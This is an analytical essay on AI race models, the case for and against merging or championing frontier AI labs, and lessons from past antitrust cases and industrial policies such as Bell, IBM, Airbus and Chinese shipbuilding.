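Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

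The equilibrium is the safety level at which no team can do better by changing its own choice. Take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose *s* = 0.5 and one then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Each extra win is worth 0.5, because its AI works half the time, so the gain is 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss are equal, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

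With five teams, the same cut still adds one percentage point to a team's chance of winning. But the team would have won only a fifth of the time anyway, so it bears less of the extra danger. All the teams therefore keep cutting until *s* = 0.2, and the risk is 80%. In general, when capabilities are unknown,

s = µ / (e × n),

with a ceiling of 1. Three teams run a risk of 67%, and four a risk of 75%. A single team has nobody to beat and would take full precautions.

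Merging the American labs would not produce that single team while China was still racing. If there were four American labs and one Chinese lab, the merger would reduce the number of teams from five to two. On these numbers, the risk would fall from 80% to 50%.

Fewer teams are not always safer, though. If µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and if each team knows its own capability, only weak teams take big risks. The more teams there are, the less likely it is that the winner is weak. The formulas in the paper yield these risks:

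| What the teams know | µ | Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Their own capability | 5 | 0.5 | 3% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 1 | 67% | 83% |

Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. With two teams, neither of which knows its own capability or the other's, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50% to zero.

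In the race model, when every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.5 means a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 1 means full safety. This result supports a common argument for backing the leading American firms, that a long lead leaves time for caution. It gives less support to merging them, because chip controls could also produce a lead over China.

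### Other models of labs and risk

More recent models mostly agree that having more labs raises the risk, but they differ about what to do. In Gan's model, each lab decides how much of its compute to put into research that makes AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all of them, and a commercial prize tends to go to whichever finishes early. A lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by enough. With *N* labs, that threshold is

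N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from.

In this model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. With three labs, a common rule that sets the same research share for all of them reduces the probability to 6%, but lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69. If the rule may delay AI by at most 12 months, the probability is 47%, so even a modest speed limit on all three labs lowers the risk slightly more than removing one lab. One lab slowing down alone achieves about 27% of what the common rule would, because its rivals slow down much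 less.

Gan fitted the model to the 75% figure, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these percentages are not forecasts. Starting from 25% instead shrinks the difference between racing and the common rule from 69 percentage points to 21. The calculation also assumes that, at a given research share, adding a lab does not itself add danger. If each lab brings its own fixed danger, individual labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

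Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare, as can regulating resources or letting a cautious public project enter. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always makes the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) earlier, but its effect on the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Selective support for champions could therefore have opposite effects on safety in two markets that differ only in the number of competing firms.

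Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competing firms may release AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait in order to learn from their rivals' experiments. Early release is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, because the firms are then likely to make the same mistakes.

Two competitors may restrain each other without a merger or a regulator, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because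 even a selfish firm prefers to wait.

The firms in this model know how large the risk is. Real executives disagree widely about it, and a firm that thinks the risk is small will race even if its rival correctly thinks it is large.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once, so a leader that sees a close rival can only cut safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep watching each other and respond, so a firm gains less from a sprint that its rival can see. This seems closer to how labs behave over several years, which favours letting rivals inspect one another.

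### A single Western project

No formal model settles whether the West should have one AGI project or several. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how the choice would affect racing, security and power, and finds most of the effects uncertain.

A single project would end the race among Western labs, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems. Teams inside the project might compete with each other, and regulation could slow the labs even if they stayed separate. Rival labs also have reasons to be careful. They examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and may win customers with a safer product.

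A single project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooled compute might lengthen it, and a country with a long lead can slow down when AI becomes most dangerous without falling behind. But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might centralise too, or try to slow the project down by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China might also find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead. That seriously weakens the argument that a lead improves safety, since it does so only if the government is willing to use it to slow down.

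A single project would have fewer security systems to defend than several labs, and more money and government expertise for defending them. It would also be a more tempting target, and spies might start targeting it earlier. Some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a project much larger than the separate labs combined could be easier to break into. Forethought thinks the government could require or provide strong security for several labs, but admits that its authors are not security experts. If securing several labs proved impossible, the case for a single project would be much stronger.

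Centralisation has a clearer effect on power, which would be easier to seize if a single project replaced competing labs. Competing labs have the expertise and motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they sell their best systems because customers would otherwise go to a rival. A single project could keep its strongest models to itself. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can work more closely with one project than with five. Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because of the risk of a power seizure, but stresses how unsure it is.

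A careful design could reduce the danger. For example, the project might only train and test the basic models, then share them with private companies that would adapt and sell them. But the project's leaders could later abandon this rule more easily than a company that needs sales to survive could abandon its customers.

Forethought argues that AI development won't necessarily centralise into a single project, though some people expect it to and so support a good version of one. Rising training costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the revenue and both cover their costs. A government that wants AI for national security can also sign contracts with several companies, as it does for other weapons.

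### How a rival might respond

The models of competing labs do not predict how a national project would affect the rivalry between countries. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as advocates of such a project usually do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They then ask what China would do if it believed the same.

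A country that sees its rival approaching a weapon that would cancel its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack first. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then they would not be racing, and the main reason for the project would disappear. It could also keep the project secret, though this would be difficult with data centres of the necessary size. Rivals might also hold off if they expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time to spare for safety. If China could steal the research, it would keep up, but protecting the research from spies would give China more reason to attack.

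Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other, and races only for fear of being left behind. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone is worth 2, both racing is worth 1, and being left behind is worth 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. If racing alone is worth 9, the threshold rises to 50%. If it is worth 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.

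Much therefore depends on how attractive leaders find winning alone. Katzke and Futerman think it should look unattractive, because even the winner risks war, losing control of its AI and losing its democracy. A leader who doubted those dangers might prefer to win alone. Inspections could reassure each side that the other was holding back, but they would not change that leader's mind.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, provocation could undo the benefits of a merger. When capabilities are unknown and µ = 1, five teams with a mild enmity of 0.3 run a 33% risk of disaster. Reducing them to two teams at the same enmity removes the risk. But if the merger looks like preparation for conquest and raises enmity to 1, the two remaining teams run a 50% risk.

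In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers: losing the race, war, and loss of control over AI. They have doubts about whether a country would launch a preventive attack, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

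They also argue that China does not yet appear, at least in public, to be racing to superintelligence. If so, an American national project intended to win a race could start one. The evidence is limited, since a secret Chinese programme would look much the same from outside. But if the American government wrongly assumed that such a programme existed, it could prompt China to start one.

This argument does not apply equally to every champions policy. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead, which need not involve such a race. Promoting exports or leaving Google intact would not threaten China's nuclear deterrent, but a state-backed merger of the frontier labs for military purposes might appear to. Selective support falls between these cases. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, count championing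 a particular developer as one form a national project could take, and they expect such a project to alarm other countries.

Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt to frontier AI, list seven ways in which the project could fail. China might overtake it, its technology might spread to terrorists, or it might start a war. AI progress might stall, the AI might escape control, or it might not give a decisive advantage. Someone might also use it to seize power at home. If the project had a 90% chance of avoiding each failure, given that it had avoided the ones before it, its chance of avoiding all seven would be 48%.

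### Politics inside the winning country

Most of the formal models leave out the risk that the winning team's leaders use their AI to stage a coup. Armstrong and colleagues give a team a value of 1 for building an AI that works, whoever controls it and whatever they do with it, so a coup would count as a complete success. Gan's model, and Fudenberg and Koh's, include the firms' possible gains and losses but not citizens' losses.

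Models of international races also simplify by treating each country as one player. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the AGI race as a contest between two identical players, which it describes as a fair picture of the United States and China, though it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be involved. This simplification leaves out the question of whether the president, Congress or a company decides how to use a lead. Rendall and colleagues raise that question when they warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

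Adding the risk of dictatorship to the race model can reverse its conclusion that merging teams is better. Suppose that dictatorship is as bad as an AI disaster, and that only a merger creates a chance of it. In the dangerous case with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, going from five teams to two raises the chance of a working AI from 20% to 50%. The merger is worthwhile unless at least 60% of the successes after it would end in dictatorship. In a less dangerous case, with µ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of a working AI rises only from 80% to 100%, so a 20% chance of dictatorship is enough to cancel the benefit.

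The more someone fears that AI will escape human control, the more political risk they should be willing to accept in return for fewer racing labs. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which helps explain why it gives so much weight to the risk of concentrated power. Someone who started from the 75% in Gan's main scenario could share all of Forethought's worries about power and still prefer a merger, provided the merger slowed the race.

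## What past national champions and antitrust cases show

Whether to merge the American labs, or to split a company like Google, depends partly on how much innovation a country loses when one firm dominates an industry. Economists have tried to measure that loss, usually by comparing technologies affected by a policy with similar ones that weren't. The American telephone monopoly is an especially useful case because the government applied two different remedies to it, 28 years apart. The Defense Department supported the company both times.

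### The Bell System

In the 1950s AT&T's Bell System controlled 85% of the country's local telephone facilities and nearly all the long-distance ones. It bought its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, which used inventions from the system's laboratory, Bell Labs. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from the rest of the system. The Defense Department objected, because Bell Labs had worked on the Allies' radar and now ran a nuclear weapons laboratory. The secretary of defense wrote that a split would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

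A 1956 antitrust settlement left Bell intact but required it to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of the free licences by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's, since inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on. It matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and field that had been cited equally often before the lawsuit.

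Citations of Bell's patents and of the comparison patents followed similar trends until 1954. From 1955, when companies could already expect free licences, they cited Bell's patents more often than the comparison patents, and the difference over five years was 17%. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32%, and large, old companies by only about 6%.

The gain came entirely outside telephone equipment, the market the Justice Department had sued to open. A newcomer could now use Bell's patents to build telephones but had hardly anyone to sell them to, because Bell had not been broken up and its local companies would connect only telephones made by Western Electric.

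Langlois argues in *Memes and Myths of Antitrust* that the settlement only formalised what AT&T was already doing. AT&T bought huge amounts of electronics and wanted its suppliers to improve, so in 1952 Bell Labs held a symposium on the transistor, for which 35 firms paid $25,000 each. This argument may well be right about the transistor, but it does not explain the 17% increase. AT&T had been charging royalties of 1% to 6% of sales, and citations rose just as free licences became a prospect. The estimate also uses only patents from before 1949, which excludes the transistor. Langlois's objection is stronger against Watzinger and colleagues' separate claim that the lawsuit helped the transistor spread faster.

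The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. The Defense Department again pressed for a settlement, but William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, refused. In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms on 1 January 1984. They had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks, and they could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

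*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) compares 232 groups of technologies in which Bell had at least five patents before the lawsuit with 6,144 related groups in which it had fewer. Patents by US inventors followed the same trend in both until the break-up was announced. Afterwards they rose 19% more in Bell's fields (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). That amounts to 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all American patents. Inventors also spread their work across 7% more of the Patent Office's narrow subfields, which suggests they were trying a wider range of approaches.

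Many people at the time feared that the break-up would harm Bell Labs. To estimate its effect, the study built a "synthetic" Bell from the patent counts of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, weighted to match Bell's record before the break-up. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than the synthetic Bell, a drop of 24%, but about 16 more highly cited ones. Bell had sometimes held back good ideas. One of its engineers built an answering machine in 1934, and managers kept it secret because they feared that customers would make fewer calls if their calls might be recorded.

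Patents are an imperfect measure, since firms with more rivals may simply take out more of them for protection. But companies outside the Bell System also increased their research spending, from about 4% of sales to about 6%. Excluding software and data patents, for which the rules had recently changed, lowers the estimate only to 16%. The 1911 break-up of Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport against rival refiners, was followed by a similar rise of 15%.

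Langlois regards the 1984 break-up as mostly deregulation. AT&T wanted to escape the 1956 restrictions and enter computing, and new carriers such as MCI were already challenging its monopoly. Even if he is right, inventors still filed the extra patents, but his account suggests that they responded more to an open network than to a smaller AT&T. Watzinger and Schnitzer write that regulators had tried for over sixty years to open the market without a break-up. They still warn that break-ups can be enormously costly and that governments should try cheaper remedies first.

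A better reply from supporters of champions is that the study counts inventions, not sales. Western Electric's successor, Lucent, merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Finland's Nokia bought the combined firm ten years later. The United States gained inventors but eventually lost its leading maker of telephone networks, which matters to a government worried about Chinese equipment. It is hard to say how far the break-up caused that loss, because Lucent's merger came 22 years after the break-up and followed a crash in telecommunications shares that had badly damaged the company.

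### The argument over IBM

Until the late 1960s IBM included software in the price of its computers, so independent software companies had to compete with software that looked free. In December 1968, with the Justice Department investigating, IBM announced that it would change its software practices. The department still sued a month later, estimating that IBM took 70% of revenue from general-purpose computers, and asked the court to break up the company. It dropped the case in 1982 without a verdict.

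Wu (2023), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, argues that the lawsuit against IBM still did a great deal of good. It helped persuade IBM to sell software separately, which made room for an independent software industry. Wu also thinks it made IBM cautious when it launched its personal computer in 1981. IBM signed no exclusive contracts and never tried to take over Microsoft, which supplied the operating system. He concedes that many other factors contributed and that nobody can defend how the Justice Department ran the trial.

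Langlois thinks IBM would have sold software separately even without the antitrust lawsuit. Its System/360 computers were modular, and rivals had begun to sell disk drives and other parts that worked with them. IBM had no good way to charge customers who ran its software on a competitor's hardware. Langlois also says IBM simply failed to see how important the personal computer would become. Truth on the Market's *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past* (2020) also casts doubt on the need for the lawsuit, because computer companies bundle and unbundle products all the time.

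IBM's lawyers warned its chief executive that bundling software would attract the antitrust authorities, and Langlois accepts that the threat may have hurried the decision to unbundle it. The remaining disagreement is about how much longer IBM would otherwise have taken, and there is no comparable company to test this against. Wu's argument about the personal computer is weaker, because IBM would have left Microsoft alone whether it feared a lawsuit or saw no future in small computers. The Bell case therefore supports Khan's claim that antitrust makes room for start-ups much better than the IBM case does.

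Whoever is right about the lawsuit, the United States kept its lead in computing after IBM, its national champion, declined. The companies that overtook IBM in personal computing included Microsoft, Intel, Compaq and Dell, all American.

### Rivalry among Japanese firms

Japanese industries with more rivalry at home exported more, especially where firms spent heavily on research, according to *Competing At Home To Win Abroad* (Sakakibara and Porter, 2001). Protection from imports was associated with weaker exports. The paper covered a broad sample of industries, measuring rivalry by how much firms' market shares changed from year to year and success by Japan's share of world exports. Many people had credited government planning for the success of Japan's exporters, which once worried Americans as Chinese AI labs do now.

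Their measure of rivalry differs from market concentration. If two firms go from shares of 60% and 40% to shares of 40% and 60%, the HHI is 5,200 in both years, but the firms are clearly fighting for customers. Ten firms that each keep exactly 10% have an HHI of only 1,000 and may hardly be competing at all. The finding supports rivalry, but it doesn't show that an industry needs many firms. Two or three American labs that kept overtaking one another would score well on this measure.

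The study does not prove that rivalry caused the exports, since a new technology could both unsettle market shares at home and open markets abroad. In later work, Porter and Sakakibara (2004) acknowledge that Japan had many policies that limited competition, but point out that the government did not apply them throughout the economy.

The car industry is the best-known case in which Japan's government tried to limit competition and failed. In the early 1960s the Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted to organise the car makers into a few large groups and keep newcomers out. Honda, which then made motorcycles, hurried to launch a small truck and a sports car in 1963, before the ministry could bar it from the industry. The ministry's bill never passed. In the 1970s Honda developed an engine that met strict new American pollution limits without a catalytic converter, and it became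 one of the world's largest car makers. The ministry's plan would have kept out one of the industry's best firms because it had not yet built a car. However, Japan had protected its car makers from imports while they were small, so Honda's success was not a result of free trade.

### State support in South Korea and China

South Korea provides some of the best evidence for industrial policy. From 1973 to 1979, its government promoted heavy industries, including steel, chemicals and shipbuilding. Governments often choose industries that would have grown anyway, which makes such policies hard to judge. Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, dealt with this by using the policy's sudden start and end and comparing targeted industries with others. The targeted industries expanded and became more competitive internationally. According to an early summary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*,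 the gains outlasted the policy, which the government cut back after the president's assassination in 1979.

Lane compares industries, so the study shows that supporting steel helped steel, but not that supporting one steel company would have worked better than supporting five. South Korea was also a military dictatorship, and it was catching up, so it could see from Japan what a modern shipyard or steelworks looked like. The drive contributed to the rise of the chaebol, the family-run conglomerates that still dominate the Korean economy, and a democracy would have to count that as a drawback.

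Evidence from China bears more directly on which firms to support. In *Picking Winners*, Branstetter, Li and Ren studied non-financial companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges between 2007 and 2018. Subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, and those companies' productivity then grew more slowly. Even subsidies for research and innovation did not raise productivity growth, though subsidies overall raised employment in the year firms received them.

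The study covers only direct subsidies, one of several ways China helps firms, and is largely descriptive. If officials gave money to companies that were already in trouble, that trouble might explain the slow growth afterwards. Marginal Revolution's *Some doubts about Chinese industrial policy* (2023) warns that estimates of this kind often depend on questionable assumptions, but adds that these estimates at least do not favour the policy. The estimates make it harder to argue that America needs champions because China is good at choosing its own.

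Support can also work better if more firms receive it. In *Industrial Policy and Competition*, Aghion, Cai and colleagues (2015) studied all medium and large Chinese enterprises from 1998 to 2007, counting subsidies, tax holidays, loans and tariffs as support. They found that support raised productivity growth when it went to competitive sectors, when the government spread it across more firms, or when it favoured younger and more productive firms. They measured competition with the Lerner index, which is the gap between price and the cost of making one more unit, as a share of the price. The index falls towards zero as competition increases.

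### Consolidation in Chinese shipbuilding

Shipbuilding seems to support the opposite conclusion. From 2006 China supported almost anyone willing to build ships, and many small, inefficient yards entered the industry. After the financial crisis cut demand, the government stopped new entry and in 2013 began to favour firms on a "White List", partly to create champions. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) examined both phases in *Industrial Policy Implementation*.

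The study had no unaffected shipyards to use as a comparison group, so it used data on individual firms from 1998 to 2014 to model when they enter, invest, produce and close. It then simulated the industry with and without each policy. China does not publish the subsidies, so the study inferred them from changes in firms' costs. It estimated that they totaled $91 billion and raised China's share of the world market by more than 40%, with most of the gain coming from Japan and South Korea.

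The table gives the extra lifetime profit that Chinese shipyards earned for every 100 yuan of subsidy. Anything below 100 is a loss by this measure. The simulations cover different periods, so comparisons within each group of rows are more reliable than those between groups.

| Policy | Extra profit per 100 yuan |
|---|---|
| All subsidies together, as China gave them | 18 |
| Subsidies for entry only | 32 |
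| Subsidies for production only | 50 |
| Subsidies for investment only | 74 |
| Production and investment, during the 2006–08 boom | 38 |
| Production and investment, during the 2009–13 slump | 70 |
| Production and investment after 2013, for all firms | 37 |
| Production and investment after 2013, for the 56 most profitable firms | 71 |

Concentrating support on the best 56 firms reduces the loss from 63 yuan in every 100 to 29, because efficient yards make better use of the money and the subsidies do not tempt weak newcomers into the industry. This is evidence for selective support. But the government included only 31 of the study's best 56 firms in its own list of 56, and it tended to favour state-owned companies. Limiting the loss to 29 yuan depends on the government choosing well, which China's did not quite manage in an industry whose technology was mostly mature.

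Even the ideal list loses money, so the case for it needs some benefit beyond the shipyards' profits. Barwick and colleagues point to trade as a plausible one, finding that a larger world fleet made shipping cheaper and increased China's trade by roughly $144 billion a year, though they do not estimate how much the country gained from this. Naval production also rose, since some yards build both merchant ships and warships. American officials could similarly argue that the main benefits of AI go to its users and the armed forces.

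The conflict with Aghion and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. Both studies favour supporting productive firms, and a list of 56 shipyards leaves plenty of room for competition. It provides little evidence about choosing three labs, let alone one. The studies differ mainly on newcomers. Aghion and colleagues found benefits from encouraging young firms across Chinese industry, whereas in shipbuilding the newcomers were mostly small, costly and often idle. Helping every start-up could fail badly in an industry where only large plants are efficient.

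### Airbus and Europe's computer makers

Airbus is probably the best example of a successful champion. France and West Germany launched it around 1970 to challenge the American makers of large airliners, and Britain and Spain later joined. Governments lent it much of the money to develop new aircraft, and it repaid the loans from sales. Its first airliner entered service in 1974 and sold so badly at first that a purely private company might well have given up. By 2003 Airbus was delivering more airliners than Boeing.

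Supporters of AI champions can reasonably point to Airbus, which succeeded in a business with enormous fixed costs. A new airliner costs billions before the first sale, and the world market has room for only a few makers. But Airbus also made that market more competitive. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s and Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997, so without Airbus nearly all large airliners would have come from Boeing. Backing a challenger to Boeing is a very different policy from backing the firms that already lead AI, even though both create a "champion". The cost of Airbus is also disputed, and the World Trade Organization found that both Airbus and Boeing had received illegal subsidies.

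European governments tried something similar in computers, with much less success. France created the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII) in 1966, and two years later Britain helped merge its main computer makers into International Computers Limited (ICL). Both governments wanted their companies to be able to compete with IBM. In 1973 CII joined Siemens and Philips in a European alliance called Unidata, but France pulled out within two years and merged CII with a company linked to the American firm Honeywell. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL.

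Airbus likely did better than Europe's computer champions partly because aircraft technology changes more slowly. An airliner design can sell for decades, so a patient government has time to catch up. Computing moved from mainframes to minicomputers and then to personal computers while Europe's champions were still trying to match IBM's mainframes. Another likely reason is that Airbus had to win over airlines around the world, while ICL and CII could rely on orders from their own governments. Airbus also drew on the money and markets of several countries from the start. The cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. AI is expensive to develop, like aircraft, but it changes quickly, like computing.

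### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who want a single American AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. Both were centrally directed, had huge budgets and reached their goals within a decade.

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each relied on several contractors rather than one champion. The Manhattan Project hired DuPont to build plutonium reactors, Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide to run uranium plants, and the University of California to run the laboratory at Los Alamos. Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making bomb material would succeed, so the project deliberately pursued several ways of enriching uranium alongside the reactors. It also developed two kinds of bomb. For Apollo, Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Moon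 rocket, and Grumman built the lander. NASA stayed in charge of all of them. Sitaraman warns that a concentrated technology industry would instead leave the government dependent on a few contractors.

The government was also the only customer. It owned the bombs, the uranium plants and the Moon rockets, and the companies had no one else to sell them to. Frontier labs sell to businesses and the public, learn from how those customers use their products, and use the revenue to attract investment. A government project that cut the labs off from the market would lose much of this, but one that let them keep selling would support companies that, unlike DuPont, are free to use the results commercially.

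The Manhattan Project and Apollo were much easier to run because each had a fixed goal, a working bomb or an astronaut on the Moon, and everyone could see whether it had been met. Engineers could work backwards from the goal, divide the work into parts and give each part to a contractor. An AI project has no such endpoint unless its leaders choose one, such as a particular score on a set of tests, and they might choose badly. If AI keeps advancing, the winner would also have to keep its lead. Apollo is a poor guide to doing that, because the United States let the programme end after reaching its goal, making its last Moon landing in 1972.

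The Manhattan Project's lead lasted about four years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos. The spying succeeded even though the project was a military programme under wartime secrecy, so putting AI research in one government project would not by itself keep it from China.

### What could carry over to AI

The Bell results are most relevant where one company controls something its rivals cannot do without. In AI this could be compute, if a hyperscaler gave its own lab better terms than it gave the labs that rent from it. The 1956 settlement suggests that free access to inventions would achieve little if newcomers still could not get compute or reach customers. The 1984 break-up suggests that separating the compute business from the lab could encourage invention elsewhere. The effect would probably be smaller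 than in telephones, because Bell had more than 85% of local service, while labs can choose among several cloud companies. Neither case is strong evidence about splitting a lab in two. The 1984 break-up separated businesses that did different jobs, while splitting a lab would divide the people and chips behind a single model, which has very high fixed costs to train.

The 19% figure itself does not carry over to AI. AI labs keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them, and telephone inventors did not need billions of dollars' worth of chips to test an idea.

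High fixed costs also limit how widely a government can usefully spread its support. Suppose a competitive model costs $10 billion to train and the government has $30 billion. It could pay for three labs, but if it divided the money among thirty, each would get $1 billion, too little to train the model. The findings of Aghion and colleagues would then support funding three labs instead of one, but they wouldn't support stretching the same money to thirty. The government could fund many more labs to research cheaper methods, since early experiments cost far less than a full training run.

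Officials will probably find it harder to choose the right firms in AI than in shipbuilding, because an efficient shipyard will probably stay efficient the next year, while an AI lab can lose its lead when a competitor finds one new method. The shipbuilding simulations favour support that ends on a fixed date, ideally after three to five years, which would at least limit the damage from a bad choice. They also suggest that subsidies do less good in a boom, when firms are already expanding as fast as they can. If chips and electricity are scarce, extra money for AI companies may mostly raise the price of both. Permits for new power plants would help more, because they would add to the supply of electricity.

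The successes of South Korea and Airbus are more relevant to countries that are behind in AI. Both had a leader to copy and a fairly clear idea of what they needed to build. European governments and China's could take some encouragement from them in trying to catch up. The United States can take less, because its officials would be trying to help firms find methods that nobody has discovered yet.

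These studies offer little evidence about a race that ends in two or three years. The Justice Department sued Bell in 1974, and the break-up took effect ten years later. A case that moved at the same pace today would finish in the mid-2030s. Anyone who expects the race to be decided before then has little reason to think a break-up would hurt or help America's chances. A lawsuit could affect companies sooner, as it did at IBM, and so could a merger of the labs, which would disrupt research while managers combined teams and computer systems. Studies that count patents over eight years or add up a shipyard's lifetime profits are not designed to measure disruption in the first year after a merger.

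## Who holds the computing power and who makes the advances

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. The United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%, the same shares that Segal gives. Companies' share of the total rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities kept buying machines, but the performance of their leading systems grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for companies' leading systems. At those rates, if the leading company and public systems had been equal in 2019, the company system would have been about eight times as powerful six years later.

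The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity, because many owners publish little. It also records where machines are located, which may differ from where their users are. Newer estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, are based on chip sales instead. *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Who owns the world's compute?*, also from Epoch AI, estimates that Google alone holds about 25% of all the compute sold since 2022, with about three quarters of that coming from chips it designed itself. The estimates exclude chips smuggled into China.

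These shares are enough for a minimum HHI. If Google has 25% and the other four hyperscalers split their 46% evenly, each of the four has 11.5%, and

HHI ≥ 25² + 4 × 11.5² ≈ 1,154.

An uneven split or a large owner among the remaining 29% would raise the figure. American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. The table gives the index for other definitions of the market and for two hypothetical mergers, counting owners without a listed share as zero.

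| Market | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All owners worldwide | Google 25%, four others 11.5% each | 1,154 |
| The five hyperscalers only | Google 35%, four others 16% each | 2,289 |
| All owners, if Google merged with one of the four | 36.5%, three others 11.5% each | 1,729 |
| All owners, if the five pooled their chips | 71% | 5,041 |
| Countries | United States 75%, China 15% | 5,850 |

So ownership of compute is extremely concentrated by country but only moderately concentrated by company. But a frontier lab looking for somewhere to train its next model has fewer options than the first row suggests, because Meta has no cloud business and many of the smaller owners could not supply enough compute.

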